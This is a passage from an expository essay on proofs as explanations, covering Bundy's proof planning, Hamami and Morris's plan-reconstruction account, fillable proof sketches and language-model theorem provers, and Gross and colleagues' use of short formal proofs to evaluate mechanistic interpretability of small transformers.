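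This is the best case for plans as explanations. A textbook proof of the special theorem would begin with the general one, and the reader might well wonder where it came from. The failed attempt shows where, and also suggests why the special theorem is true. After one move, the second list in qrev is no longer empty, so we must consider lists other than nil to describe what qrev does.

### What makes a plan good

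Bundy needs criteria for choosing between plans because every proof has a trivial plan. For a proof of 665 steps, we could write a tactic that applies the steps in order. It would construct the proof but explain no more than the proof does. Bundy proposes nine criteria. He does not sort them by purpose, but some mainly concern explanation and others mainly concern proof search.

| Criterion | What it asks | Mainly relevant to |
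|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The tactic constructs the proof | Both |
| Intuitiveness | The plan divides the proof as mathematicians feel they do | Explanation |
| Psychological validity | Experiments show that people structure the proof this way | Explanation |
| Expectancy | There are grounds for predicting success | Both |
| Generality | The plan accounts for many proofs | Both |
| Prescriptiveness | The plan leaves little to search for | Search |
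| Simplicity | The plan is short to state | Explanation |
| Efficiency | The tactic runs quickly | Search |
| Parsimony | A few plans account for many proofs | Explanation |

Generality and parsimony together are close to Kitcher's idea that explanations reach many conclusions with few patterns of argument. Bundy uses intuitiveness and psychological validity mainly as sources of ideas, so they carry less weight than one might expect. He compares himself to a linguist, who writes one grammar for a language without claiming that any speaker has it in their head.

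For the keypad theorem, the plan "divide each number by 37" is correct, simple and efficient, leaves nothing to search for, and works for any short list of numbers. The plan therefore rates highly on these criteria, even though the proof it produces does not explain the theorem.

Expectancy is the most distinctive of the nine criteria. Bundy wants a "story" that explains why a plan often works and lets us predict when it will succeed or fail. He makes part of this exact by giving each method an expectancy formula, which states that if a goal meets the method's conditions and its tactic succeeds, the result will have the effects the method specifies. He proved such a formula for an early form of rippling from the formula for a single rewriting step, and then proved one for a simple induction plan from the formulas for its parts.

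The formula includes the words "if the tactic succeeds" because Bundy wanted to use plans in undecidable theories, and a program that always predicted correctly whether a plan would work would make such a theory decidable. A plan can still show which steps might fail. In Bundy's simple induction plan, rippling may fail, but if it succeeds then fertilization must succeed too. Similarly, in the list example, we can expect the proof of the general theorem to go through because its hypothesis holds for every L, and we can expect trouble with the special theorem because it allows only nil.

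### How proof planning worked in practice

In *Proof Planning* (1996), Bundy reported that CLAM found plans for a high percentage of its test theorems and seldom backtracked, using only about a dozen general tactics. The same approach was also used to verify the design of a complete microprocessor. In his 2002 critique, however, Bundy acknowledged that several of his original hopes had not been met.

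He had expected a program to finish the plan before it ran any tactics. This proved impossible because the program often could not check a method's conditions without the actual formula. Before it can ripple, for example, it has to check whether a rule matches some part of the goal and whether there is a sink. The simplest way to get that formula is to run the earlier tactics, so CLAM ended up alternating between planning and executing. A system by Christian Horn did no planning and ran each tactic as soon as its conditions held, and it did about as well as early versions of CLAM. Leaving F and G open in the list example recovers a little of the original idea, since the program can continue planning before it has the exact theorem.

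This is a bigger problem for prediction than for explanation. Once the proof is finished, the plan still shows what each part was for. But a plan that we can complete only by carrying it out gives us little reason in advance to believe that a proof exists.

The second difficulty is that plans cover only familiar patterns of reasoning. Some theorems need a new pattern, or an old tactic where its conditions exclude it, and CLAM cannot find their proofs. Bundy mentions Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a breakthrough of this sort. He suggests letting the program take an arbitrary logical step when everything else has failed, but admits that it is unclear what account one could then give of the step. This is awkward for an account of explanation, because an unfamiliar step is often the one that most needs explaining.

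Researchers also risked overfitting their methods, because they designed them with a handful of examples in mind and adjusted them until those examples worked. The methods could turn into special-purpose code that failed on new problems and had no intelligible rationale. Bundy recommends testing on many varied examples from independent sources and recording how often the program uses each method. Without such tests, a plan may seem to give a general reason for success when it only describes the cases its designer had already seen.

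People who worked with the planner also had to learn its vocabulary. XBarnacle, an interactive version of CLAM, could show users which condition had prevented a method from applying, but they first had to know what fertilization and wave-fronts were. "Fertilization" is easy to replace with "use of the induction hypothesis", but "wave-front", Bundy's term for a marked difference, has no ordinary equivalent. More seriously, users could not direct the program to a proof outside its stock of methods, even if they could see one.

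### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

Hamami and Morris hold that a reader understands a proof if and only if the reader has rationally reconstructed its plan. For them a plan is a tree of intentions, an idea they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The intention to prove the theorem is at the root. Each intention divides into more specific ones, until those that remain are intentions to draw a single inference.

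Suppose we want to show that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. We might treat even and odd n separately, which divides one intention into two smaller ones and a final step that combines the results. Intentions divided in this way form a tree. To understand the proof, a reader must see how each intention divides and be able to reproduce the reasoning behind each choice. A reader who can do this for only part of the tree understands only the corresponding part of the proof.

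Their main test is a short proof by James McKay that is easy to check but puzzling to read. It concerns groups, which are sets with an operation, written as multiplication, such that (ab)c = a(bc), multiplying by some element 1 leaves every element unchanged, and every element has an inverse. McKay proves that if a prime p divides the number of elements n of a finite group, the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p.

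McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. We can choose the first p − 1 elements freely, and the last must be the inverse of their product, so there are nᵖ⁻¹ such lists. If we rotate a list by moving its first element to the end, the product is still 1. A list whose elements are all equal does not change when rotated. Any other list has exactly p different rotations, because p is prime. If r lists have all their elements equal and the others form s sets of p rotations each, then nᵖ⁻¹ = r + sp. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it also divides r, which is the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1.

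A reader can verify all this and still wonder why anyone would think of rotating lists. McKay's introduction explains the idea through the case p = 2. In the multiplication table of a group, 1 appears exactly once in each row. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. The 1s on the diagonal correspond to the solutions of x² = 1, and if the number of rows is even, the number of these 1s must be even too. In Hamami and Morris's example, a group of six elements, four 1s are on the diagonal and the other two form a pair. For larger primes, the proof uses lists of p elements instead of pairs, and rotations instead of mirror images.

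Hamami and Morris conclude that the puzzled reader could follow how the proof was divided into parts but could not reproduce the first choice, and that McKay's remark supplies what was missing. This supports their account, but it is a single case that they chose and analysed themselves. The example also does not separate understanding the proof from understanding the theorem, because the table with its mirror-image pairs helps with both.

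In *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, Hamami and Morris imagine a mathematician and a computer that find the same proof, the computer by random search. They would say that only the mathematician's proof has a plan, so the plan must belong to whoever produced the proof. Bundy instead attaches plans to the proofs themselves and allows one proof to have several equally good plans.

They also object that Bundy's plans are complete and uniform from the start, which leaves no room for the practical reasoning by which a mathematician builds a plan step by step. This seems too strong, because CLAM does build its plans step by step. In the list example, it abandons one approach and works out a better theorem based on how the first attempt failed. Hamami and Morris have a stronger objection, which Bundy concedes, that real proofs combine more varied kinds of reasoning than his methods cover.

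Bundy's conditions and effects are exact enough for a program to test, but they cannot be used to determine whether a person has understood anything. Hamami and Morris describe what a person must do to understand a proof, but they do not explain what makes a step of practical reasoning good. Bundy's methods would partly answer that question for proofs by induction.

### When a clear plan fails

A plan can be clear and still fail. For example, suppose we try to prove the false claim that x + y = S(x + y), where S gives the next number, by induction on y. In the step case, the goal x + S(y) = S(x + S(y)) becomes S(x + y) = S(S(x + y)), which follows from the hypothesis. Rippling and fertilization both work as planned. The proof fails in the base case, which requires x = S(x). Someone who heard only about the step case could understand the whole strategy and still end up believing the false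 claim.

Bundy can answer that this was never the plan of a proof. His correctness criterion requires the tactic to construct the proof when we run it, and the formal system would reject this one. This answer works for finished proofs, but it means that we cannot tell from a plan alone whether it explains anything. His expectancy criterion calls for reasons to think that a plan will work, but he deliberately does not require a guarantee. Bundy, Mateja Jamnik and Andrew Fugard later studied a related risk in schematic proofs, which are procedures for generating a proof of each case of a theorem.

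Hamami and Morris are more exposed to the objection, because they separate understanding a proof from verifying it. They argue that verifying a proof is about whether its steps are legitimate, whereas understanding it is about the thinking that led to those steps. They count the ability to answer a sceptic's doubts about correctness as part of verification. It seems to follow that a reader could reconstruct the whole plan of a faulty argument and never notice the fault. We do often understand what someone was trying to do in a proof that does not work. Understanding a plan is therefore compatible with the theorem being false, so it cannot by itself amount to understanding why the theorem is true.

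A failed plan can still explain something. The first attempt to prove the special theorem about lists shows why direct induction fails and what a better hypothesis would need, but it does not explain the theorem until the repaired proof succeeds.

### Plans from language models

Language models have brought planning back into theorem proving, usually in a looser form than Bundy's. *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* (2025) is the closest to his work in its aim, which is to extract strategies from language models for use in conventional provers. It cites Ireland and Bundy's 1996 paper on learning from failed proofs.

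*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes Isabellm, a system for the proof assistant Isabelle. A language model drafts an outline of the proof, and another part of the system tries to fill the gaps one command at a time. If a gap can't be filled, the system tries to repair the outline. Isabellm proved some lemmas that Isabelle's standard automatic tools failed to prove. Hou had language models write all of the system's code, and found that even the best models available at the time had difficulty implementing the filling and repair reliably.

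The outline partly serves as a proof plan, and the repairs resemble Bundy's critics. But Hou's outlines lack general conditions and effects that would explain why their parts should fit together. Isabellm can, however, use a small statistical model, trained on past attempts, to estimate the probability that Isabelle will accept a given command, based on features such as the type of command and the number of goals left to prove. This may greatly reduce the search, but it is not expectancy in Bundy's sense, because a probability does not explain why the command should work.

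*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) presents ReCent-Prover, which adds planning to lemma retrieval and reflection to proof checking. The paper describes how a library of lemmas is often too large for a language model to process at once, so the model has to plan without access to every lemma it could use. This resembles the difficulty that forced CLAM to alternate between planning and execution. Other recent provers, such as the one in *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), break a goal into smaller goals and prove those separately.

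Hamami and Morris's earlier view implies that a proof has no plan to reconstruct if a language model produced it without planning. In their later paper, they say that a reader can treat such a proof as if a rational person had planned it. Their example is a short proof by induction, produced by a system called NaturalProver, that readers can follow as they would a textbook proof. The reader then constructs a plan instead of recovering one. This change lets their account apply to more proofs, but it also brings them closer to Bundy, because what matters is now whether a good plan fits the proof, not whether anyone had that plan in mind.

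## The view that an explanation is a sketch whose gaps can be filled

A plan can be clear even though the proof behind it fails. A third view excludes such plans by requiring that someone could write out the missing proof. On this view, we can trust a sketch because it points to a complete formal proof, and it explains the theorem by giving the main steps of that proof.

The best-known version of the first half of this view is the "derivation-indicator view", which the philosopher Jody Azzouni put forward in 2004. Azzouni held that an ordinary proof indicates one or more derivations, or formal proofs, even though nobody writes them down. Azzouni wanted to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which results are established, even though the proofs they read are in ordinary language and no machine could check them as written. Azzouni thought that derivations explain this agreement,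 but not that ordinary proofs reduce to derivations.

That claim is about trust, and it becomes an account of explanation only if we add that the steps an author chooses to state are the ones that show why the theorem is true. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport comes closest to adding this in his work on how to lay out proofs.

### What it means to be able to fill a gap

Hamami (2019) notes in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* that many people think the notion of formal proof, together with suitable axioms, already settles what makes a proof rigorous. Published proofs are not formal, so the usual defence of this view is that someone could make them formal. In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami considers three ways to understand this defence.

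If a step is free of gaps only when somebody has written out its derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as complete. If it is enough that a derivation exists, the test is far too easy to pass. The prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, has a formal proof in Isabelle, so a "proof" that jumped from the axioms to the theorem in a single step would count as having no gaps.

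Most defenders want something in between. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane wrote that a proof in practice is a sketch, detailed enough for a routine translation into a formal proof. Hamami objects that people who formalise proofs almost never find the work routine, so it is unclear what "routine" means here.

Carl and Koepke's *Interpreting Naproche* offers some evidence for Azzouni's side. Their program turns proofs in ordinary language into derivations, and while building it they found many ways in which parts of a text indicate parts of a derivation. But the texts are simple, and the hard cases for the view are long research proofs. Pelc (2014) argues that formal derivations are too long to be the source of our confidence in theorems. This argument has less force for the long proofs that people have since formalised, though mathematicians were usually confident of those theorems before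 then. Azzouni, too, came to doubt that mathematicians have enough access to derivations for these to explain what mathematicians do.

### Gaps that mathematicians accept

Mathematicians leave many gaps on purpose. The philosopher Don Fallis distinguished three kinds of gap in 2003, which Hamami describes as failures of communication, performance and evaluation:

- An enthymematic gap is a step that the author has in mind but does not state.
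- An untraversed gap is a step that the author has not tried to verify directly.
- An inferential gap is a mistake. The argument that the author has in mind is not a proof.

A reader cannot tell from the word "clearly" whether the author worked out the step, assumed it would be fine, or got it wrong. This is awkward for the derivation-indicator view, because an author who has never checked a step does not know that there is a derivation for it to indicate.

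Line Edslev Andersen interviewed eight mathematicians about how they review papers, and found that their practices limit the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. Referees may also ask an author to cut detail from the straightforward parts. In *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen studied a doctoral student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft for an expert audience. Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with journal editors, reports that referees sometimes disagree about whether a proof has a substantial gap.

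### Ways to mark the gaps

Lamport wanted readers to choose for themselves how much detail to see. In a structured proof, every step has a number and a proof of its own, which may consist of further numbered steps. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) applies this structure to a four-sentence proof from a calculus textbook that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there.

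The exercise reveals two omissions in the textbook's proof. The proof applies the mean value theorem, which requires the function to be continuous, but never mentions continuity. Lamport adds a sub-step that derives continuity from an earlier theorem in the book. The proof also ends with the inequality f(b) > f(a) without explaining why this establishes the theorem. Lamport advises writers to imagine a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion, because "every gap could hide an error that makes the entire result wrong".

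A reader of a structured proof can stop opening lower levels once she understands why the statement is true. This is a reasonable account of how one proof can serve both a student and an expert. It also implies that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, whereas on the derivation-indicator view it depends only on the proof.

Freek Wiedijk's formal proof sketches keep closer to ordinary prose. In *The formal proof sketch challenge*, he writes them in the language of Mizar, a program that checks proofs and tags any step it cannot justify. His *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* includes a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of whole numbers. The sketch follows the textbook closely and has 14 lines, eight of them with error tags. The complete version has 31 lines and adds, for example, the condition that the fraction's denominator is not zero, which the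 proof needs to clear the fraction.

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs for writing formal proofs and checking every step. In both, an author can mark a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then treats the statement as proved, checks everything else, and prints a warning.

Large formalisation projects often begin with a blueprint, a document that divides a proof into definitions and lemmas small enough to formalise one at a time. Software links each lemma to its formal version and draws a chart of which lemmas depend on which, coloured to show progress. In 2023, Terence Tao and volunteers used a blueprint to formalise, in about three weeks, a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers with few distinct sums. A volunteer on such a project can fill one gap without knowing what the lemma is for. This makes blueprints an efficient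 way to divide the work, but it also means a group can fill every gap in a sketch while few of its members understand the whole proof.

### The square root of 2 in three gaps

The top level of the structured proof by Lamport (1993), in *A proof of the irrationality*, makes a convenient sketch. In slightly different notation, we suppose that √2 is a fraction and argue as follows:

1. There are whole numbers a and b, with no common factor greater than 1, such that a² = 2b². [gap]
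2. a is even. [gap]
3. b is even. [gap]
4. So 2 is a common factor of a and b, which contradicts line 1.

If we put "sorry" in the three gaps, a proof assistant checks only that the contradiction follows from lines 1 to 3, not the lines themselves.

To fill the first gap, we write √2 as a fraction and divide the top and bottom by their greatest common factor, which gives a/b. Squaring √2 = a/b and multiplying by b² gives 2b² = a². Lamport goes down two further levels to show that the division leaves no common factor, a step most authors would skip.

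For the second gap, a² is even because it is twice b². If a were odd, we could write it as 2k + 1, and its square would be 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. So a is even.

For the third, we write a as 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even for the same reason that a is.

Suppose the author instead fills the second gap with the more general lemma that if a whole number n divides a², then n divides a. Taking n to be 2 gives line 2, and applying the lemma to b² = 2c² gives line 3. If the author marks the proof of the lemma as "sorry", the proof assistant still accepts the outline. But the lemma is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2.

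The mistake matters even though √2 is irrational, because the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion when 2 is replaced with 4 throughout. If √4 equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a² and, by the lemma, 4 divides a. Writing a as 4c gives b² = 4c², so 4 divides b as well, which is a contradiction. The proof assistant accepts this outline too, and the conclusion is that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2.

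In Fallis's terms, the author has left an inferential gap. When a proof assistant accepts an outline with gaps, we learn only that the theorem follows from the unproved statements, not that those statements are true or that anyone could prove them.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Language models made it practical to produce such sketches in large numbers. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues introduced the approach in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) to make use of the vast amount of existing informal mathematics. They tested it in Isabelle on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at high-school competition level, and reserved half of them for the final test.

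The first stage produces an informal proof, or draft. In some experiments a person wrote the draft, and in others a language model produced 100 attempts at each problem. Nobody checked the drafts, since a draft only had to lead to a good sketch.

In the second stage, a language model called Codex translated the draft into a formal sketch. Its prompt included three examples of the task, drawn from 20 that the researchers had prepared by hand. The sketches repeated each piece of the informal proof as a comment just before its formal counterpart.

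One example problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft reduces this to showing that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1. A square is never negative, so 0 ≤ (a − 5/28)². Expanding this and multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and 25/28 is less than 1. The formal sketch states these facts in order and leaves their proofs blank.

In the third stage, an automatic prover tried to fill every blank. It ran 11 standard tactics and then Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a problem to several other provers. An attempt failed if any blank remained, and a proof that contained "sorry" did not count.

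The automatic prover alone solved 20.9 per cent of the test problems. It solved 39.3 per cent with sketches based on human proofs, and 38.9 per cent with sketches based on the drafts of the largest language model. When Jiang and colleagues removed the informal proof from the method, the success rate was 34.0 per cent, and when they instead removed the automatic prover, it was 30.3 per cent. The sketches were therefore useful even when no draft guided them, but the language model could not reliably supply the small steps itself.

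### Provers that revise their sketches

These figures are now out of date. By late 2025, the best provers could solve nearly every problem in miniF2F. Several of them still work from sketches, but failing to fill one gap no longer ends the attempt.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, was trained partly on proofs built by filling the gaps in a sketch. A large general-purpose model divided a theorem into lemmas and wrote a Lean outline with "sorry" in place of their proofs. A smaller model then tried to prove the lemmas one by one. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance introduced the same year, proves lemmas before it attempts the main theorem and keeps them for later use.

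Hilbert, a 2025 system from researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, can divide a proof into lemmas repeatedly, down to a fixed depth. It first tries to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, a general-purpose language model writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch with unproved lemmas, and Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. A specialised prover then tries each lemma. If it cannot prove one, Hilbert treats that lemma as a new theorem and sketches a proof of it. The system uses Lean's error messages to correct sketches and proofs that fail the check.

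When a system fails to prove a lemma, it can divide the lemma further if it is hard, but it has to change the sketch if the lemma is false. For example, a prover could test the general lemma that n divides a whenever n divides a² on small numbers, find the counterexample n = 4 and a = 2, and add the condition that n is prime. The rest of the outline for √2 would stay the same, while the outline for √4 would fail, as it should, because √4 is rational.

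Hou's Isabellm (2026) also repairs its outlines. In some other systems, the language model writes its sketch in a small special-purpose language, and a trusted program expands each line into the exact statements that need proof. This makes a missing condition less likely to go unnoticed. All these systems, like Bundy's plans, end with a formal check, so a bad sketch may waste time but can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

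### Does a fillable sketch explain?

Hamami's one-step proof of the prime number theorem already suggests that fillability is not enough. Its single gap can be filled, because a complete formal proof exists, but nobody would learn from it why the theorem holds. One might reply that a sketch needs a reasonable number of steps, each small enough to fill easily. The following sketch meets that standard. Again we suppose that √2 is a fraction:

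1. There are whole numbers a and b, with no common factor greater than 1, such that a² = 2b². [gap]
2. a and b are both multiples of 3. [gap]
3. So 3 is a common factor of a and b, which contradicts line 1.

We can fill the second gap by listing the remainders a and b can leave when divided by 3. There are nine pairs, and a² and 2b² leave the same remainder only if a and b are both multiples of 3. A computer can check this instantly, and the proof is correct. But most readers will wonder what 3 has to do with the square root of 2. The sketch also gives little guidance about other numbers. For example, the same check fails for √7 because 1² and 7 × 1² both leave a remainder of 1.

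The sketch with the false lemma is more helpful, although nobody can fill its gap as it stands. It shows a factor passing from a² to a and then to b, so the fraction cannot be in lowest terms. The same idea works for √3, √5 and √7. Even the counterexample is instructive, because 4 can divide a² with one factor of 2 coming from each copy of a, but a prime cannot be split in this way. A reader who finds and repairs the gap will probably understand the irrationality of √2 better than one who has checked nine pairs of remainders.

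A defender of the view can answer that the faulty sketch explains the theorem only because a sound version of it exists, since we need the lemma only for n = 2, where it is true. This seems right. The same sketch is just as clear and suggestive when we apply it to √4, but it cannot explain why √4 is irrational, because √4 is rational. So a sketch of a proof does seem to need gaps that someone could fill, perhaps after a repair that keeps the main steps. It also needs well-chosen steps, and knowing that the gaps can be filled does not help us choose them.

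Wiedijk's main example, a proof of Newman's lemma from a textbook by Henk Barendregt, shows how much depends on the choice. The lemma has the same conclusion as the Diamond Lemma but a weaker assumption. When single steps lead from one point to two others, there must be paths from those two to a common point, but the paths can be of any length, not just single steps. As before, there are no endless paths, so every path can be continued to an end point, from which no step leads.

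Barendregt's proof calls a point ambiguous if paths lead from it to two different end points. The central claim is that every ambiguous point has a step to another ambiguous point. A single ambiguous point would therefore start an endless path of them, which is impossible. The textbook supports the central claim with two diagrams and no explanation. Barendregt thought he remembered once failing to explain the proof to the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn.

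Wiedijk's sketch spells out the diagrams. Suppose paths lead from M to different end points, M₁ and M₂. If both paths can begin with the same step, that step leads to an ambiguous point. Otherwise they begin with steps to two points, M′ and M″. Paths lead from these to a common point, and from there to some end point M₃. Since M₁ and M₂ differ, M₃ differs from at least one of them. If it differs from M₁, then M′ is ambiguous, and if it differs from M₂, then M″ is.

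Filling this gap explains much of why the lemma is true. The textbook also states that it is enough to show that each point leads to only one end point. The formal version of that remark needs a separate proof of several lines, which is mostly bookkeeping. Mizar cannot distinguish the two gaps, since both are statements without a justification.

John Alan Robinson, who invented resolution, thought that formalising a proof usually destroys its explanatory power. Lamport's levels partly address this problem by letting a reader hide the detail, and in Wiedijk's sketch of the diagrams some added detail helps. But somebody still has to decide what belongs at the top level. A mathematician can choose steps that a reader will find informative, whereas an automatic prover that revises its sketch until every gap closes is as likely to keep the nine pairs of remainders as the argument about primes.

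## The view that a network is explained only by a short formal proof

A mathematician's proof sketch is useful partly because someone could write out the full proof. For a neural network, the obvious complete proof is to run it on every possible input, which nobody could finish for a large network. Gross and colleagues use proof length to test explanations. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without checking every input, and the better we understand it, the shorter the proof should be.

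The explanations to be tested come from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's weights to work out what procedure it follows. They might conclude, for example, that one part of a network picks out the largest number in a list and another part copies it to the output. Such an account can sound right but be too vague to check or leave out something important. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), turning an account into a proof lets researchers assess how accurate and how simple the account is.

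In a 2025 interview on episode 40 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Jason Gross said that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. It became a way to measure understanding because proofs about large networks are so hard to get.

### Measuring an explanation by its proof

Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy. We can judge the proof by its length and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy. At one extreme, we can prove that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent without looking at the network. At the other extreme, the brute-force proof consists of running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy.

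We can also shorten a proof without understanding the network, by accepting a weaker bound. If a network is always right, running it on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50 per cent, and takes half as long as running it on all of them. On this view, an explanation is valuable only if it gives a better trade-off between the bound and the length of the proof.

Every proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. In the compromise above, the program counts the correct answers on half of the inputs and divides by the total number of inputs. The argument is that checking the other half could only add to the count.

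Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the argument is tiny compared with the record of running the program. They do not count the time spent finding the proof. A person can read the argument to see why the bound is valid and leave the arithmetic to a computer, which partly answers the worry that nobody could read a proof with millions of steps.

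### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four numbers. They studied one closely and then confirmed that the others work in much the same way.

In a step called attention, the network gives each of the four numbers in the list a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each number from 0 to 63 has its own row of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network averages the four numbers' rows, weighted by their shares, adds a small correction that depends on the last number, and returns the answer with the highest value.

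The network finds the largest number in a list because larger numbers get higher scores. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4, so in the list 12, 50, 7, 20, nearly all the attention goes to 50. In the row for 50, the answer 50 has the highest value, so the network returns 50. The rows for numbers below about 7 are less reliable, but only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on the scores, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

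### A proof with fewer cases

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, one they call cubic, and 100 shorter ones. The cubic proof is the clearest example of how facts about a network can shorten a proof.

There are 7,500 lists that end in 20, have 50 in one of the first three places, and have numbers smaller than 50 in the other two. The 50 can go in any of three places, and there are 50 choices for each of the other two numbers. The brute-force proof runs the network on every one of these lists.

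The cubic proof first uses the fact that the network averages rows. The list 12, 50, 7, 20 mixes two lists that each repeat a number: 12, 50, 12, 20 and 7, 50, 7, 20. In each list, the averaged rows put any given wrong answer ahead of or behind the right one by some margin. Gross and colleagues prove that the margin for the mixed list always lies between the margins for the other two. If the right answer wins in both of those, it must also win in the mixed list, so we need to test only the lists with repeated numbers.

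Order hardly matters, so the proof then loses little by assuming the least favourable arrangement instead of testing the 50 in each of its three places. It makes a similar worst-case allowance for the small effect of position on the averaged rows.

With these two reductions, 50 tests cover all 7,500 lists. If the network passes 48 of the tests, it must be right on at least 3 × 48², or 6,912, lists. This bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts the other 588 lists as failures, although the network may get many of them right.

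Finally, each part of the calculation depends on only one or two things. A number's score depends on the number, its position and the last number in the list, but the number and its position affect the score separately. The program can therefore work out all the scores and rows once, store them in tables and look them up.

Covering all possible lists this way takes about 179,000 tests instead of 16.8 million runs of the network. Each test involves at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and the repeated one. The number of tests therefore grows roughly as the cube of the number of allowed values, which gives the proof its name. It grows only slowly with the length of the list, unlike the number of runs in the brute-force proof.

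To see how much this helps, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, including some for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent for these lengths, in under two minutes. They estimate that brute force for lists of 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

The cubic proof requires little understanding of the network. Gross told AXRP that the only insight needed is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and that the proof treats everything else as error.

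### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The cubic proof still tests each repeated number separately. The shorter proofs group together all the numbers that are sufficiently far below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group, which works because attention gives those numbers very little weight. But these proofs count every list in which another number is too close to the largest as a failure. Such lists make up about 7 per cent of all lists for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

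| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 per cent |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent |
| Cubic | 33.5 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Smaller numbers grouped | 2.1 million | 70.2 per cent |
| The same, with worst cases added separately | 2.1 million | 34.9 per cent |
| Grouped, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2.1 million | 31.6 per cent |

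The drop from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent comes from one choice about how to combine errors. For example, one part of a network might contribute 10 in case A and −10 in case B, while another contributes −10 in case A and 10 in case B. The total is always 0, but adding each part's lowest value gives −20. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of one part into the calculation for the other and taking the worst case only of what remains.

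Among proofs of the same length, the quality of the explanation seems to affect how tight the bound is. Some of the shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which the score depends only on a number's size. The more closely a network's scores fitted this pattern, the tighter the bound. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks.

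Across proofs of different lengths, however, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this by comparing a short proof to a compressed file, which usually loses some of the original. Neither the length of a proof nor the tightness of its bound is therefore enough by itself, since a proof can be short because it leaves out many inputs.

They also report that they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that researchers can use proofs to grade explanations than that proofs can provide them.

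### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise, by which Gross and colleagues mean small contributions with no known pattern. They usually cancel out in practice, but it is hard to give a short proof that they do.

Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as the sum of 1,000 small numbers stays between −5 and 5. Half the numbers are 0.01 and half are −0.01, so the true total is 0. If we prove only that each number lies between −0.01 and 0.01, we have to allow for any total from −10 to 10, so we cannot rule out a wrong answer. Even if the signs were random, the total would typically be only about 0.3 away from 0. We could add the numbers up to find the exact total, but they may be different for every input, in which case we would have to check every input.

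The problem gets worse when one layer feeds into another. Suppose each layer at most triples the error it receives and adds a new error of at most 0.1. The bound on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 1.3 after three. After ten layers the bound is nearly 3,000, even if the errors mostly cancel and the actual error never rises much above 0.1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network, where the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, they separated out the main patterns and found that the remaining noise could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Raising an input number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is almost harmless.

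However, multiplying out the tables takes a lot of computation, and the shortest proofs have to avoid it. A crude measure of the size of each table gives a bound of 2,732 instead of 1.85. A more careful method, which takes time proportional only to the number of weights, gives 97. Even with this bound, the network might attend more to a number 13 below the largest than to the largest itself. Using this method lowered the average provable accuracy from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent.

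They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, or at least none that a person could understand. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle.

### Addition, groups and language models

Later work applied the method to networks that do more than find the largest number. One standard example is a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder on division by 113. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out the procedure that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in it. To assess a possible answer c to the sum of a and b, the network calculates

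cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k and adds the results. For a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is 37. Then a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. Any other answer gives a lower total.

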